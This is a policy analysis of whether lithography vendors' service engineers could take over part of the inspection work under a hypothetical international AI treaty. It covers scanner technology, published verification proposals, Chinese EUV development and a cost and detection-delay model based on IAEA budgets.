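# Using lithography vendors' field service engineers to reduce the cost of treaty inspections

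## What would treaty inspectors need to check on lithography machines?

A lithography machine, or scanner, uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, which are then cut into computer chips. Every advanced AI chip is made using one. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed that a treaty limiting advanced AI should require these machines to be tracked, much as nuclear treaties require tracking of the material and equipment for making bombs. No such treaty is in force as of December 2026. If governments signed one, inspectors would have to check the machines inside chip factories, known as fabs. The companies that make the machines already send engineers into fabs to install, maintain and repair them, and those engineers might be able to take over some of the inspectors' work.

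### The machines and their makers

To print one layer of a chip, a fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. The scanner then projects the image of a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, onto the film at reduced size. Chemicals wash away part of the film, other machines etch or fill the pattern underneath, and the wafer returns for its next layer. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think-tank report in favor of tighter controls on sales to China, a modern 7-nanometer logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. ("7-nanometer" is the name of a generation of manufacturing process; lower numbers mean denser circuits.)

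The wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how fine a pattern it can print. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometer light and focus it with lenses. The most capable of these, called immersion machines, hold a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometer light, which they produce by vaporizing 50,000 droplets of tin per second with a laser. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machines steer it with mirrors. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs between $150 million and $400 million.

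Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* describes that monopoly as the prize of a 30-year race and notes that all of today's most advanced AI chips contain semiconductors made with EUV. ASML also ships 90 percent of immersion DUV machines. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon make DUV machines too. The EUV monopoly may not last. In December 2025, Western media reported that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory produce an EUV machine, according to War on the Rocks.

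A treaty that covered only EUV machines would leave out immersion machines, which can also make advanced chips. A chipmaker can expose the same layer two, three or four times on an immersion machine to get finer features than one exposure would give, a technique called multi-patterning. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC sold 7-nanometer chips in 2022 without a single EUV machine. Multi-patterning is expensive, but a government that cared enough would pay for it. The American Enterprise Institute puts the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometer process at 40 to 50 percent above that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC, with as few as one chip in five usable. Even so, it expects China's several hundred immersion machines to be capable of printing the 1.6 million AI processor dies that the Chinese company Huawei wants in 2026.

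Scanners appeal to treaty designers because they are few, large and hard to replace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, compared with a few hundred EUV machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes control of chipmaking equipment and fabs as the most upstream enforcement point and compares it, while cautioning that the parallel is imperfect, to restrictions on uranium enrichment technology. However, the same scanner can print phone chips one week and AI chips the next, so inspectors could use a scanner count to estimate the maximum number of AI chips a country could make, but someone would still have to track the chips to establish how many it does make.

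### What the treaty proposals ask for

The fullest account of how to check chipmaking machines is Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker imagined an agreement under which each state formally declares its AI chips and the machines that make them, and inspectors check the declaration. The state would list the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each chip and machine, and keep the list up to date. Baker then worked through the ways a state might cheat.

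A state might declare its machines honestly but understate their output. To detect this, inspectors in Baker's scheme would fit instruments to the machines or their power supply, track the fab's purchases of materials, and monitor what leaves through the gates. A state might also hide extra machines inside a declared fab. Inspectors would search for these, compare the building with its declared layout to find secret rooms, and watch the gates for incoming machines or components. To find a wholly secret fab, Baker would rely on satellites and other national intelligence, records of equipment suppliers' sales, and short-notice inspections of suspect sites. Retired machines would go to designated facilities, where inspectors or unattended cameras would watch their destruction. Baker presents these measures to show that nuclear methods could carry over, and says explicitly that they are not a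 policy recommendation.

According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), inspectors who find EUV machines in a fab can tell roughly what kind of chips it can make, and they can put an upper bound on how many by counting its lithography machines. The American Enterprise Institute's figures illustrate such a bound. An immersion machine has a theoretical maximum of about 2.4 million wafer passes a year. At 80 passes per wafer, one machine doing every step could finish at most 30,000 wafers of 7-nanometer chips a year, and fewer once multi-patterning adds passes. Real fabs spread the steps over many machines, including older ones, so inspectors would need to count the whole fleet. Wasil and colleagues foresee evasion through concealed manufacturing capacity.

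*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes putting inspectors and cameras in fabs, interviewing employees and auditing inventories. Scher and Thiergart rate these measures as highly feasible and think they could start in under a year, given the political will. They give supply-chain tracking, which would cover EUV machines, a lower rating of medium feasibility and a timeline of one to three years. Intelligence agencies and an international body would share the tracking work. The paper does not specify how the tracking would run from day to day.

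The most recent of the four, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), is a complete draft treaty. It would halt production of AI chips at any fab where monitoring is not feasible. Selling or transferring chipmaking equipment, even within one member state, would require the consensus of an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips because chips age in a few years, while a country that stockpiled machines and then left the treaty could keep producing chips for many years. The treaty's technical body would oversee the closure or conversion of any monitored fab. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

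None of the four proposals gives the machine vendors' staff a role in inspecting chip production. The closest they come is in their provisions for informants. Baker wants broad authority to interview people and collect tips, Wasil and colleagues list contractors among potential whistleblowers, and the draft treaty protects suppliers and contractors who report violations and voids any non-disclosure agreement that would stop them. A service engineer could use any of these channels. But a whistleblower comes forward once, after seeing something wrong and usually at some personal sacrifice, while an inspectorate needs routine reports that nothing is wrong. The wider literature is similar. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including three of these four, and found fab inspections in only three. Their tables include whistleblowers and interviews but not vendors' engineers.

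### The list of tasks

No single proposal sets out everything an inspectorate would have to do about scanners. Taken together they imply the following.

1. Confirm that each declared machine exists. An entry on a list can cover for a machine that has gone somewhere else.
2. Confirm that it is the machine on the declaration. A serial plate is easy to copy, so the model and the main components have to match as well. An immersion machine standing in for an older scanner would change what the fab can make.
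3. Confirm that it is where it should be, and has not been away since the last check.
4. Confirm that it is running or idle as stated, and if running, roughly how hard.
5. Confirm that nobody has modified it.
6. When it retires, confirm that somebody has disabled it and that it stays disabled, along with any parts that could keep another machine going.
7. Look for machines that nobody declared.

These checks would differ in cost. An inspector with a list could confirm in an afternoon that a fab's declared machines exist and are in the right places. Confirming that a machine is running as stated is harder, because a single visit reveals little about what the machine does on other days, which is why Baker wanted instruments that record continuously.

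Modifications are probably the hardest thing to check for on a declared machine, and recent history suggests that checking for them matters. The American Enterprise Institute describes immersion machines that ASML legally shipped to China and buyers then upgraded to make more advanced chips. In December 2024 the US government restricted licenses for software that could reconfigure DUV machines for multi-patterning. A declaration can thus go out of date even if the machine never moves, and an inspector would have to know the machine well to notice. Baker raised the possibility of inspecting chipmaking machines directly for a slightly different purpose, to check that they build required features into the chips. He warned that this might be much harder technically than inspecting chips, more disruptive to the fab and a greater threat to its secrets.

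Unlike the checks listed above, the search for undeclared machines has no declared entry to start from. Nuclear inspections built around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The problem is smaller in chipmaking for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build covertly today, and they expect that to hold for some years. They add that tracking chipmaking equipment would help once smaller quantities of computing power become dangerous and smaller fabs become worth hiding. Until then, cheating seems likelier to involve an extra machine in a declared fab, among dozens of legitimate ones.

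### People already beside the machines

In this report, the operator is the chipmaker that runs the inspected plant. The vendor is the company that makes the machine and usually services it, such as ASML. The inspectorate is the international body that would verify the treaty and employ its inspectors. A field service engineer works for the vendor, not the operator or the inspectorate.

To tell whether a scanner had changed since last year, an inspectorate would need people who understand a machine with 100,000 parts. For EUV, nearly all such people presumably learned their trade at one company. The inspectorate could spend years training its own staff, or it could ask the vendor's engineers to report on the machines they already open for service. Immersion machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and ASML often provides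 it on site, including in China. The inspectorate would not pay for these visits, and using them would reduce both of Baker's worries about inspecting chipmaking machines, disruption and secrecy. The fab stops the machine for service anyway, so writing a report during the job would not interrupt production further. The report would also expose few new secrets, because the engineer already sees the inside of the machine and the room around it.

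The vendor also has information that no single engineer does. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine* reports that ASML has told American officials it knows the exact location of every EUV machine it has produced, including decommissioned ones. ASML also says that only it can transport the machines, that it monitors them online, and that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs. It was responding to a suspicion that one of the machines had reached China, so these claims are a company's defense of its own controls. If they are mostly true, a private firm already does much of what the first three tasks on the list require for EUV machines, for its own commercial reasons. An inspectorate could compare the vendor's records with a state's declaration, which would provide a check that the inspected state does not control.

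Vendors' field service engineers already work on the machines at someone else's expense. They are trained, have a reason to look inside, and work for a company that keeps records, but they have no duties under the treaty. The operator is the vendor's customer, and the inspectorate so far has no relationship with either. An engineer who found an unexplained module in a scanner would presumably tell a manager at the vendor, and the vendor would decide whether to tell anyone else.

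## What do service engineers do in a fab, and what can they see?

ASML's first-line support engineers are generalists who work inside the customer's fab. Second-line engineers specialize in one part of the machine and step in, often from a desk, when the first line cannot fix a fault. ASML's *Our business strategy* profiles a second-line engineer, Edison Alameda, who supports EUV machines from Chandler, Arizona. The profile is corporate publicity, but it describes the routine in enough detail to infer much of what an engineer would know.

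### A day's work

Alameda starts at seven with the pass-down report, in which the night team lists the customer's problems and what engineers did about them over the past 12 hours. He and the first-line engineers decide which problems are most urgent and who should take them. Later he shows the customer his analysis of each problem and the plan for fixing it. When a machine stops working, first-line engineers go to it while he studies its data traces (sensor readings over time) and coordinates the repair remotely. He specializes in positioning (the moving stages that carry the wafer and the mask), and other specialists cover other modules.

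ASML says that local teams resolve about 95 percent of issues and call on a regional network when they lack the capacity or the skills. A small group of people therefore see the same machines week after week and should notice changes, which would help an inspectorate. But if that group kept quiet about something, few colleagues from elsewhere could contradict them. ASML's *US Customer Support at a glance* describes some engineers who stay with a single fab and others who travel the world to install machines, move them and deal with serious breakdowns.

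Alameda also schedules planned maintenance, which the customer has to agree to. A stopped machine can cost a chipmaker thousands of euros per minute, according to ASML's recruitment page *Customer Support*, and Alameda asks for extra time on a machine only when he has data to justify it. The operator therefore has a lot of influence over when anyone opens a machine, and an operator with something to hide could delay a visit. The delay would reduce its output if the machine was already failing, and the engineers would probably wonder about the reason for it.

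### How often is an engineer there?

Using service engineers is appealing partly because they seem to be in the fab all the time. In December 2026, ASML's recruitment page listed more than 10,000 customer support engineers for more than 5,000 lithography machines in customers' fabs. The older *US Customer Support at a glance*, undated but online in November 2025, lists more than 6,000 engineers and more than 4,000 machines. Hiring may not explain the whole difference, since ASML elsewhere counts around 10,000 customer support *employees*, including applications specialists, who help customers tune their production and may seldom open a scanner.

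ASML does not have enough engineers to keep one beside every machine around the clock. Even if the higher figure is right and all 10,000 work in fabs, there are only two per machine. Two engineers working 40-hour weeks could cover at most 80 of the week's 168 hours, or just under half, and holidays, training and travel would reduce that.

A fab with 20 scanners and average staffing would have 40 vendor engineers, with nine or ten at work at any given hour. Halving that to allow for holidays and desk jobs leaves four or five. So a large fab probably has vendor engineers on site day and night, though any one machine may go days or weeks without anybody opening it. These are averages, and the real distribution depends heavily on the type of machine.

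The claim that service engineers are present almost continuously is best supported for EUV machines. The few hundred EUV machines are concentrated in a handful of chipmakers' fabs. ASML says its newer, more complex systems, including EUV, still rely heavily on human expertise even as its AI diagnostics improve. The 12-hour handovers in Arizona are also consistent with a team that works around the clock.

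**Immersion DUV.** A large fab with dozens of immersion machines probably has a resident team too. Engineers may visit a smaller fab mainly for repairs and for the specialized maintenance due about every six months. Six months is long enough for a fab to alter a machine and change it back. In China, coverage also depends on whether governments keep letting foreign engineers service the machines.

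**Old DUV.** The claim mostly fails for these machines, which could easily go years without a visit from their maker. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, says that about 95 percent of the systems it sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and many have passed to new owners. Nearly all PAS 5500 machines, a model introduced in the early 1990s, still work, and ASML plans to support them until at least 2035. But their owners do not always need ASML. Its training centers teach customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines, and independent firms also repair old ones. ASML also reports that it is losing knowledge of the PAS 5500 as experienced engineers retire.

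The gap for old DUV machines matters less than its size suggests, because they cannot print the finest layers of an advanced chip. But they can print the coarser layers, and anyone building a scanner in secret could use them for spare parts.

Nikon and Canon also have field engineers, but figures comparable to ASML's are hard to find. Canon does not make immersion machines, so Nikon's immersion scanners, which account for most of the shipments that are not ASML's, would matter most to a treaty. Nikon's engineers presumably see these scanners about as often as ASML's engineers see its immersion scanners. Owners probably do much of the work on the two companies' other machines, as they do on ASML's older ones. An inspectorate that signed up only ASML would get no reports on Nikon's machines, which would give a state that wanted to avoid scrutiny a reason to buy from Nikon.

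### What telemetry and service logs record

Information can come from an engineer's memory, the machine's own data, and the vendor's paperwork, and each has different gaps.

Telemetry is operating data that a machine sends to its vendor. ASML says its lithography systems produce real-time data from more than 100,000 sensors and actuators (motors and other devices that move parts). Much of this data presumably never leaves the machine, which uses it to correct itself. ASML does not publish a list of the data it receives, but the uses it describes give some idea. Alameda continuously monitors the health of his customers' machines on dashboards and uses predictive analytics to anticipate faults. Other ASML software looks for low productivity in a customer's fab, which requires rough data on how many wafers a machine processes and how long it stands idle. Data on how much a part has been used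 also helps predict when it will wear out.

The vendor of a connected machine could probably tell an inspectorate whether the machine ran on a given day and how heavily it was used. This is close to the continuous record that Baker wanted instruments to provide. ASML has cited its online monitoring in its own defense.

Older machines may send the vendor little or no data, so an inspectorate should not assume that every machine is connected. Chipmakers also guard production data closely, so what reaches the vendor depends on what each customer allows. (Alameda mentions respecting the sensitive nature of his customers' information.) A machine that stops sending data may have been moved, or it may have lost power or its network connection.

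Engineers record problems and the actions they took in a pass-down report. A useful repair log would also have to identify the machine, the date, the fault and any parts replaced, since the next engineer depends on it. The supply of parts also leaves a record. ASML fills more than 99 percent of parts requests within 24 hours from stocks kept near its customers, and it reuses 90 percent of the parts that come back from the field and its factories. A dated entry for a machine's serial number is decent evidence that the machine was in that fab on that day. If a busy machine has needed no parts for a year, either it has been unusually reliable or someone other than the vendor is repairing it.

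Telemetry can cover every hour of the year, but it records only what sensors measure. Service engineers can notice other things, but only during their visits, and they write their logs in order to fix machines. If an unfamiliar scanner appeared in the next bay, an engineer would certainly see it but would have no place on the form to report it.

### The inspection tasks one by one

The table below lists the seven checks an inspectorate would have to make and two more questions it would like answered. It assumes an EUV or immersion machine that the vendor services regularly. Nearly every answer is worse for an old DUV machine that the owner maintains.

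| Question | Can a service engineer answer it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does the declared machine exist? | Yes, in normal work | The engineer repairs it |
| Is it the machine on the declaration? | Yes, in normal work | The right parts and procedures depend on the exact model |
| Is it in the right place, and has it stayed there? | Yes at each visit; between visits, with a small extra step | Someone has to look for gaps in the telemetry |
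| Is it running as stated? | With a small extra step | Someone has to compare usage data with the declaration |
| Has anybody modified it? | Usually, in normal work | The engineer knows what should be there, at least in the modules he or she opens |
| Is a retired machine disabled, with its parts accounted for? | With an extra visit | Nobody calls an engineer to a machine that is not in use |
| Are there undeclared machines? | Only in the same room, or if they are the vendor's and need its service | Engineers go where the customer sends them |
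| What are the chips for? | No, apart from weak hints | The work does not require it |
| What is in other rooms, or inside other makers' tools? | No | The engineer has no access and often no expertise |

Engineers would be best at verifying a machine's identity and location. A false serial plate might fool a visiting inspector, but an engineer who orders parts for the machine and runs its diagnostics would soon find that it was the wrong model. Moving a machine unnoticed would also be difficult. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes ASML's most advanced EUV machines as about the size of a school bus and weighing 180 tons. ASML sells a relocation service in which its own engineers plan the move and reinstall the machine, so the vendor would have a record of a legitimate move.

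Engineers could help most with identifying modifications, because a generalist inspector would be so bad at spotting them. The vendor makes some of the biggest modifications itself. ASML's latest standard EUV model, the NXE:3800E, processes 220 wafers an hour, 37 percent more than its predecessor, and in 2025 the company upgraded machines already in customers' fabs to the same specification. An inspectorate that only counted machines would miss that increase in capacity. The vendor would have records of all these upgrades because it sold them.

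Changes that an owner makes without the vendor are harder for engineers to detect. An engineer who opens the affected module will probably notice a part that ASML did not supply. But second-line engineers specialize, and one who came to repair the wafer stage might have no reason to look at the light source. Software changes may leave no visible trace. To check for such changes, engineers could also compare all of the machine's hardware and software with the vendor's last record of it. They could perhaps do this during planned maintenance, although it would lengthen a stoppage that costs the customer money every minute. Some uses that matter to a treaty require no modification. For example, a chipmaker can use multi-patterning on an unaltered immersion machine, and the evidence would be in the machine's production settings.

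Service engineers don't routinely visit retired machines. An engineer might well help to decommission a scanner, and could certify that it no longer worked. But the inspectorate would have to pay for a special trip to confirm a year later that the scanner was still in pieces, and sending an engineer would then offer little advantage over sending an inspector with a camera.

A resident engineer is familiar with the machines in the fab and might notice an undeclared one. An extra ASML scanner in a declared fab would need service and parts, so its owner would have to tell the vendor about it or maintain it without the vendor's help. The engineer might also notice a scanner of another make, but could not say much about what it did, and would know nothing about machines in a building across the road.

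For a treaty on AI, the most important question is what the chips are for, and engineers are poorly placed to answer it. They need to know whether the pattern lands where it should, which they can check without knowing what the circuit does. The largest AI processors fill most of the area that a scanner can print in one exposure, so a layout with a single huge chip per exposure may indicate AI processors. However, some processors for ordinary servers and network equipment are also very large, and customers would soon object to an engineer who took an interest in their designs.

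### Machines with no foreign engineers

Engineers from ASML or Nikon visit machines their companies made when the owner invites them. The owner of a secret fab would not invite them, and a Chinese-made scanner would not need their service. This is the largest gap in the idea, and there is a current example of it.

The Chinese EUV prototype revealed in December 2025 stood in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, where no service call would have taken an ASML engineer. Reuters, citing two people with knowledge of the project, reported that former ASML engineers on the team reverse-engineered the company's machines and finished the prototype in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not produced working chips. Recruits received identity cards in false names, and nobody outside the compound was supposed to know they were there. In April 2025, when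 by this account the prototype was already complete, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a production-ready machine, but nothing in his remark suggests that ASML knew how far the project had got.

According to Reuters, the builders salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the real buyer. Auctions in China were selling older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. ASML says it knows where all its EUV machines are, but an inspectorate would need equally good records of components and old DUV machines to catch a project like this by tracking supplies. It would also want to know where retired engineers had gone, but European privacy laws limit how far ASML can track former employees.

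How much the prototype matters depends on how soon it can make chips. In *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, van Gerven (2025) was dismissive from the start, arguing that hundreds of laboratories could generate EUV light if they tried. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. As of August 2026, the prototype had made none, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first working prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips. A Chinese team could be faster because it knows that EUV lithography is possible and has ASML's machines to copy.

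In October 2026, a senior Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype EUV light source. It said that 90 percent of the components were Chinese and promised a commercial product in three to five years. It is unclear whether the light source is connected to the Shenzhen machine. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, gives its power as 15 watts and says long-term stability is also a problem. ASML's first prototype system in 2010 had a one-watt source, and chipmakers could start volume production only when the company reached 250 watts in 2018. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China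 can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Optics are another obstacle. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen prototype lagged largely because its builders could not get optics like those that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

Chinese immersion machines are much closer to use. Potkin reported in July 2026, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was leading the first mass production. The plan was to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC and two other large Chinese chipmakers. Potkin's source said that the machines needed further testing and were far from matching ASML's. James compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130. A UBS analyst thought that China's lithography industry was about where ASML had been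 in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*.

If those plans hold, China will have about 25 Chinese-made immersion machines by the end of 2027, alongside several hundred from ASML. Foreign vendors' engineers could then still report on roughly nine in ten of the country's immersion machines, provided they kept their access. That figure somewhat overstates their usefulness, because a government that meant to cheat would put the forbidden work on the machines that foreigners never touch. SMIC also uses ASML's scanners, so a visiting ASML engineer might at least see the Chinese machines in its fabs. But Huawei is testing an advanced Chinese DUV machine on its own production lines, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). A foreign engineer may never have a reason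 to visit those lines.

Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that physical access to an EUV machine does not bring the maintenance capability needed to run it at competitive performance and scale. If so, a state that diverted an ASML machine to a secret site, without the vendor's support, would probably get much less out of it than a declared fab would. An obvious way around this is to hire people who used to maintain such machines, and Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen project particularly targeted recently retired ASML engineers.

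Chinese lithography companies will also need service engineers, and a treaty could require the same reports from them. These engineers would know about machines that foreign engineers don't, including any in fabs their government had kept secret. But they would work for a state-owned company in the country under inspection.

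## How much inspection effort could their reports replace?

Vendors' engineers see EUV machines more often than any other kind, so their reports could probably spare inspectors the most work on those machines. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much work, but it covers only the easier checks, which confirm that each declared machine exists, matches its declaration and is where it should be.

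### A simple model

The model has five inputs, and only the first has much evidence behind it.

- There are 314 EUV machines, which fits published counts of a few hundred.
- They stand at 60 sites, about five to a site (assumed).
- An inspection takes four person-days, for example two inspectors for two days (assumed). A person-day is one inspector's presence at a site for one day.
- Inspectors would visit each site every month without the engineers' reports, and every three months with them (assumed).
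- An engineer spends 15 minutes a week on each machine, confirming its identity and location and filing a report (assumed).

Monthly visits would take 60 × 12 × 4 = 2,880 person-days a year. Quarterly visits would take 60 × 4 × 4 = 960, which is 1,920 fewer, or a two-thirds cut. To replace the dropped visits, the engineers would make 314 × 52 = 16,328 checks a year, which at 15 minutes each would take about 510 eight-hour days. If an engineer's day counts the same as an inspector's, total labor would fall by 1,410 days, or roughly half.

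The result depends heavily on the number of sites. Dropping eight visits a year saves 32 person-days per site, however many machines are there, while the engineers' work grows with the number of machines. A handful of chipmakers own most EUV machines, so 60 sites may be an overestimate. With 20 sites, inspectors would save only 640 person-days, not much more than the 510 the engineers would spend. With 16, the net saving in labor would be about zero. Inspectors might need more than four person-days per visit at such large sites, which would increase the saving. The arrangement saves the most labor when machines are spread across many sites, but those machines are also less likely to have a resident engineer.

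Older machines make this problem worse. Checking the more than 5,000 ASML machines in customers' fabs every week would take over 8,000 engineer-days a year, and vendors' engineers rarely visit many of those machines.

### The price of an inspector's day

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides the best available figures for what an inspector costs. It runs nuclear safeguards, the measures for checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, the same as in 2025. According to the IAEA's *Annual Report 2024*, its staff spent 14,777 days in the field on verification that year. Dividing one by the other gives:

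€171.4 million ÷ 14,777 days ≈ €11,600 per day

The two figures come from different years, but this makes little difference. In 2023 the IAEA had a regular safeguards budget of €162 million and spent 14,302 days in the field, which works out to about €11,300 per field day. Including that year's €28 million of extrabudgetary money, mainly from voluntary contributions, raises the cost to €13,300. Field days may include some travel and rest, in which case a day inside a plant costs more than any of these figures.

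The 1,920 person-days saved would be worth about €9 million a year. This estimate divides the €68.6 million budgeted for the three divisions that carry out inspections by the 14,777 days, which gives about €4,600 a day. Using the full €171.4 million gives €11,600 a day and a saving of about €22 million. That is too high, because most of the money pays for things that would continue if inspectors traveled less, such as laboratories, software and the analysis of information at headquarters.

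Even €9 million may be hard to save. The IAEA has a core group of over 275 inspectors, who spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 50 each. They presumably spend the rest of their working year preparing visits, evaluating results and training. At 50 field days each, 1,920 days would take about 38 inspectors. The inspectorate would save the full €9 million only if it employed 38 fewer people, and it could not do that if somebody still had to evaluate the data from every site. Canceling trips alone would not save much. Across the whole IAEA, including its work on nuclear power and medicine, salaries and benefits take 74 percent of the operational regular budget and travel only 4 percent.

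### What the saving would have to pay for

The vendor would expect payment for the 510 days its engineers spend on checks. At an assumed €1,000 a day, this would cost about €0.5 million a year.

That price holds only if the check does not stop the machine. A stopped machine can cost thousands of euros a minute. Even at €1,000 a minute, stopping every EUV machine for 15 minutes a week would cost chipmakers about €245 million a year, more than the IAEA's budget for nuclear verification. The weekly check could therefore include reading a serial number and the machine's logs, but not opening a cover. Searching for modifications would have to wait for planned maintenance.

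**Training.** At about two support engineers per machine, at least 600 people might need to learn what to report and to whom. Training each of them for one day a year would take more time than the checks and cost another €0.6 million. Training only two or three people per site would be cheaper, but a government that wanted to suppress a report would have fewer people to silence.

Engineers will mistype serial numbers, and chipmakers will move machines before updating the paperwork, so some checks will produce false alarms. If one check in a thousand produced a false alarm that required a four-person-day visit, these visits would take about 65 person-days a year, worth €0.3 million. At one in a hundred, they would take 653 person-days, a third of the saving, and at about one in 34 they would cancel out the saving entirely. A phone call or a photograph would probably settle most such cases,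 but an inspectorate that accepted a photograph from the site would be relying on the people it was supposed to check.

**Authentication.** The inspectorate would need to confirm that the engineer who signed each report had sent it and that nobody had altered the attached data. Much of the cost of these checks would be fixed, because a secure reporting system for 300 machines would probably cost nearly as much to build as one for 3,000. The IAEA budgets €25.0 million a year for providing and developing its instruments and €18.2 million for safeguards information technology. A scanner inspectorate would need far less equipment, but even a tenth of that €43.2 million would use up about half of the €9 million.

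An engineer who reports a customer could lose their career and perhaps have to leave the country. The inspectorate would have to promise to provide lawyers and several years' pay. It might seldom have to pay out, but it would need to set money aside from the start to make the promise believable.

Paying a vendor for its engineers' time is easy to arrange, but compensating it for lost business is harder. A vendor that lost the sale of a single EUV machine because a customer resented the reports would lose far more revenue than the inspectorate saves in a year.

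Engineers' time, training and occasional false alarms would cost about €1.4 million in total. That would leave about €7.5 million a year for authentication, legal protection and compensation, which could plausibly use all of it. The reports therefore seem to save inspectors' time, but could easily save no money overall.

### What happens to detection

Fewer visits also mean slower detection. If a machine disappears at a random time and the next visit always reveals that it is gone, the average delay before detection is half the interval between visits. That is 0.5 months with monthly visits and 1.5 months with quarterly ones.

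Weekly reports could make up for this. Let *r* be the engineers' reporting reliability, meaning the chance that a violation, if there is one, is reported by the engineers in a position to see it. If they report the missing machine, the inspectorate learns of it after half a week on average, or about 0.12 months. If they do not, the inspectorate learns of it at the next quarterly visit. The mean delay in months is then:

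0.12*r* + 1.5(1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.9, the mean delay is 0.26 months (about 8 days), roughly half the 0.5 months with monthly visits. With *r* = 0.5, it is 0.81 months (about 25 days), which is longer than with monthly visits. With *r* = 0, the reports do not shorten the delay, and it is the full 1.5 months. The new arrangement matches the delay with monthly visits when *r* is about 0.72.

A state that knew the inspection dates would move the machine just after a visit, and just after a weekly check if it could. This would double every delay in the calculation, but the break-even value of *r* would stay at 0.72.

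More frequent reports would help little. Even if engineers could report a missing machine the moment it left, *r* would still have to be at least two-thirds, because the inspectorate has given up two of every three visits. Giving up fewer visits would help more, as the table shows.

| Inspectors visit | Person-days a year | Person-days saved | Mean delay without reports | *r* needed to match monthly visits |
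|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 2,880 | None | 0.5 months | None |
| Every two months | 1,440 | 1,440 | 1 month | 0.57 |
| Every three months | 960 | 1,920 | 1.5 months | 0.72 |
| Every six months | 480 | 2,400 | 3 months | 0.87 |

Visits every two months would keep three-quarters of the saving from quarterly visits, and the engineers would need to report only 57 percent of violations. Going from quarterly to half-yearly visits would save just 480 more person-days and require an *r* of 0.87. An inspectorate that was unsure of its engineers should probably start with visits every two months.

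The formula assumes that the engineers either report the missing machine at the first opportunity or never do. If each weekly report instead had an independent 50 percent chance of mentioning it, the mean delay would be only about 10 days, because an engineer who left it out one week would have another chance the next. Carelessness works roughly like this, so an inspectorate could tolerate a lot of it. But an engineer who keeps quiet out of fear or for money will probably keep quiet the following week too.

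How much these delays matter depends on what a state could do in the meantime. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium (roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb) within a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. A stolen EUV machine is far less urgent. The thieves would have to transport it, reassemble it in a clean room and get it working without the vendor. This would presumably take months, and making a useful number of AI chips would take even longer.

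For EUV machines, then, quarterly visits alone might detect a missing machine soon enough. The inspectorate could save the same 1,920 person-days without asking the engineers for anything. This is perhaps the strongest objection to crediting the saving to their reports, since the saving comes from making fewer visits and the reports only shorten the resulting delay in detection. The reports' value depends on how much a treaty's members would pay to learn of a missing machine a month earlier. They might pay a good deal, since an early warning would give them time to find the machine before it started making chips.

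The calculation also assumes that a visit always reveals the violation. That is reasonable for a missing EUV machine, but an inspector could overlook a modified one for years. Engineers' reports would then be worth more than calculated, because they might be the only way to detect the modification.

### Reliability when there is something to report

The break-even value of 0.72 is harder to reach than it may sound, because *r* is the product of several probabilities. The engineers must still have access to the site, notice that a machine is missing and tell their employer, and the employer must tell the inspectorate. If each of these had a 90 percent chance of happening, given the ones before it, *r* would be only 0.66.

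Having several engineers at a site might make a report more likely. If three engineers each had an independent 50 percent chance of reporting a violation, at least one would do so 87.5 percent of the time. But they work for the same company, depend on the same customer and may live under the same government, so whatever keeps one from reporting will often stop the others too.

Routine reports provide almost no evidence about *r*. Suppose one group of engineers would report a missing machine 95 percent of the time and another would do so 10 percent of the time. If no machine goes missing for five years, each group will file about 82,000 accurate reports that everything is in order, and the inspectorate will be unable to tell the groups apart. It will have learned that the engineers can identify a machine and seldom raise false alarms, which is useful for estimating costs. To learn about *r*,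 it would need to see what they do when there is a violation.

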